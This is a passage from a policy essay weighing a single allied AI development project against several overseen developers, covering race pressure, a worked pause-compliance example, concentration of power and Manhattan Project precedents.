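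A single project might also reduce the pressure to race. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, has said even developers who worry about the technology fear slowing down because a rival company or country could overtake them. Suppose four allied developers and one foreign developer agree to a pause, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of keeping to it. All five would keep to it 17 per cent of the time. If the four allies merged into one project with the same 70 per cent chance, the pause would hold 49 per cent of the time. But if inspections raised each developer's chance to 95 per cent, all five would keep to the pause 77 per cent of the time without a merger. Merging the allies could also alarm the foreign developer and make it less likely to slow down.

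The most serious objection to a single project is that whoever controlled it would control the most capable AI, and rival companies and other governments might be unable to resist its misuse. Kryś and colleagues see decentralised development as one way to limit this concentration of power, though it would also give powerful models to people nobody can supervise. Having several developers under strong oversight would avoid both extremes.

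International ownership would only partly solve this problem, because the country that hosted the computers and most of the staff could take over the project. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that largely ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. A promise to share control of an American AI project would be credible only if the allies who joined had working copies of its models or enough computers of their own.

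A single project could also commit everyone to one mistaken method. Its leaders could pay for rival teams, as the Manhattan Project did when it tried several ways of enriching uranium at once. But they would decide which teams continued, and an outside inspector would have no other developer to compare the project with. Allied governments could instead share research on safety and security, inspect one another's developers and let several organisations build models. They could still merge those organisations later if the danger grew, whereas they might be unable to break up a single project once its leaders controlled the most capable AI.
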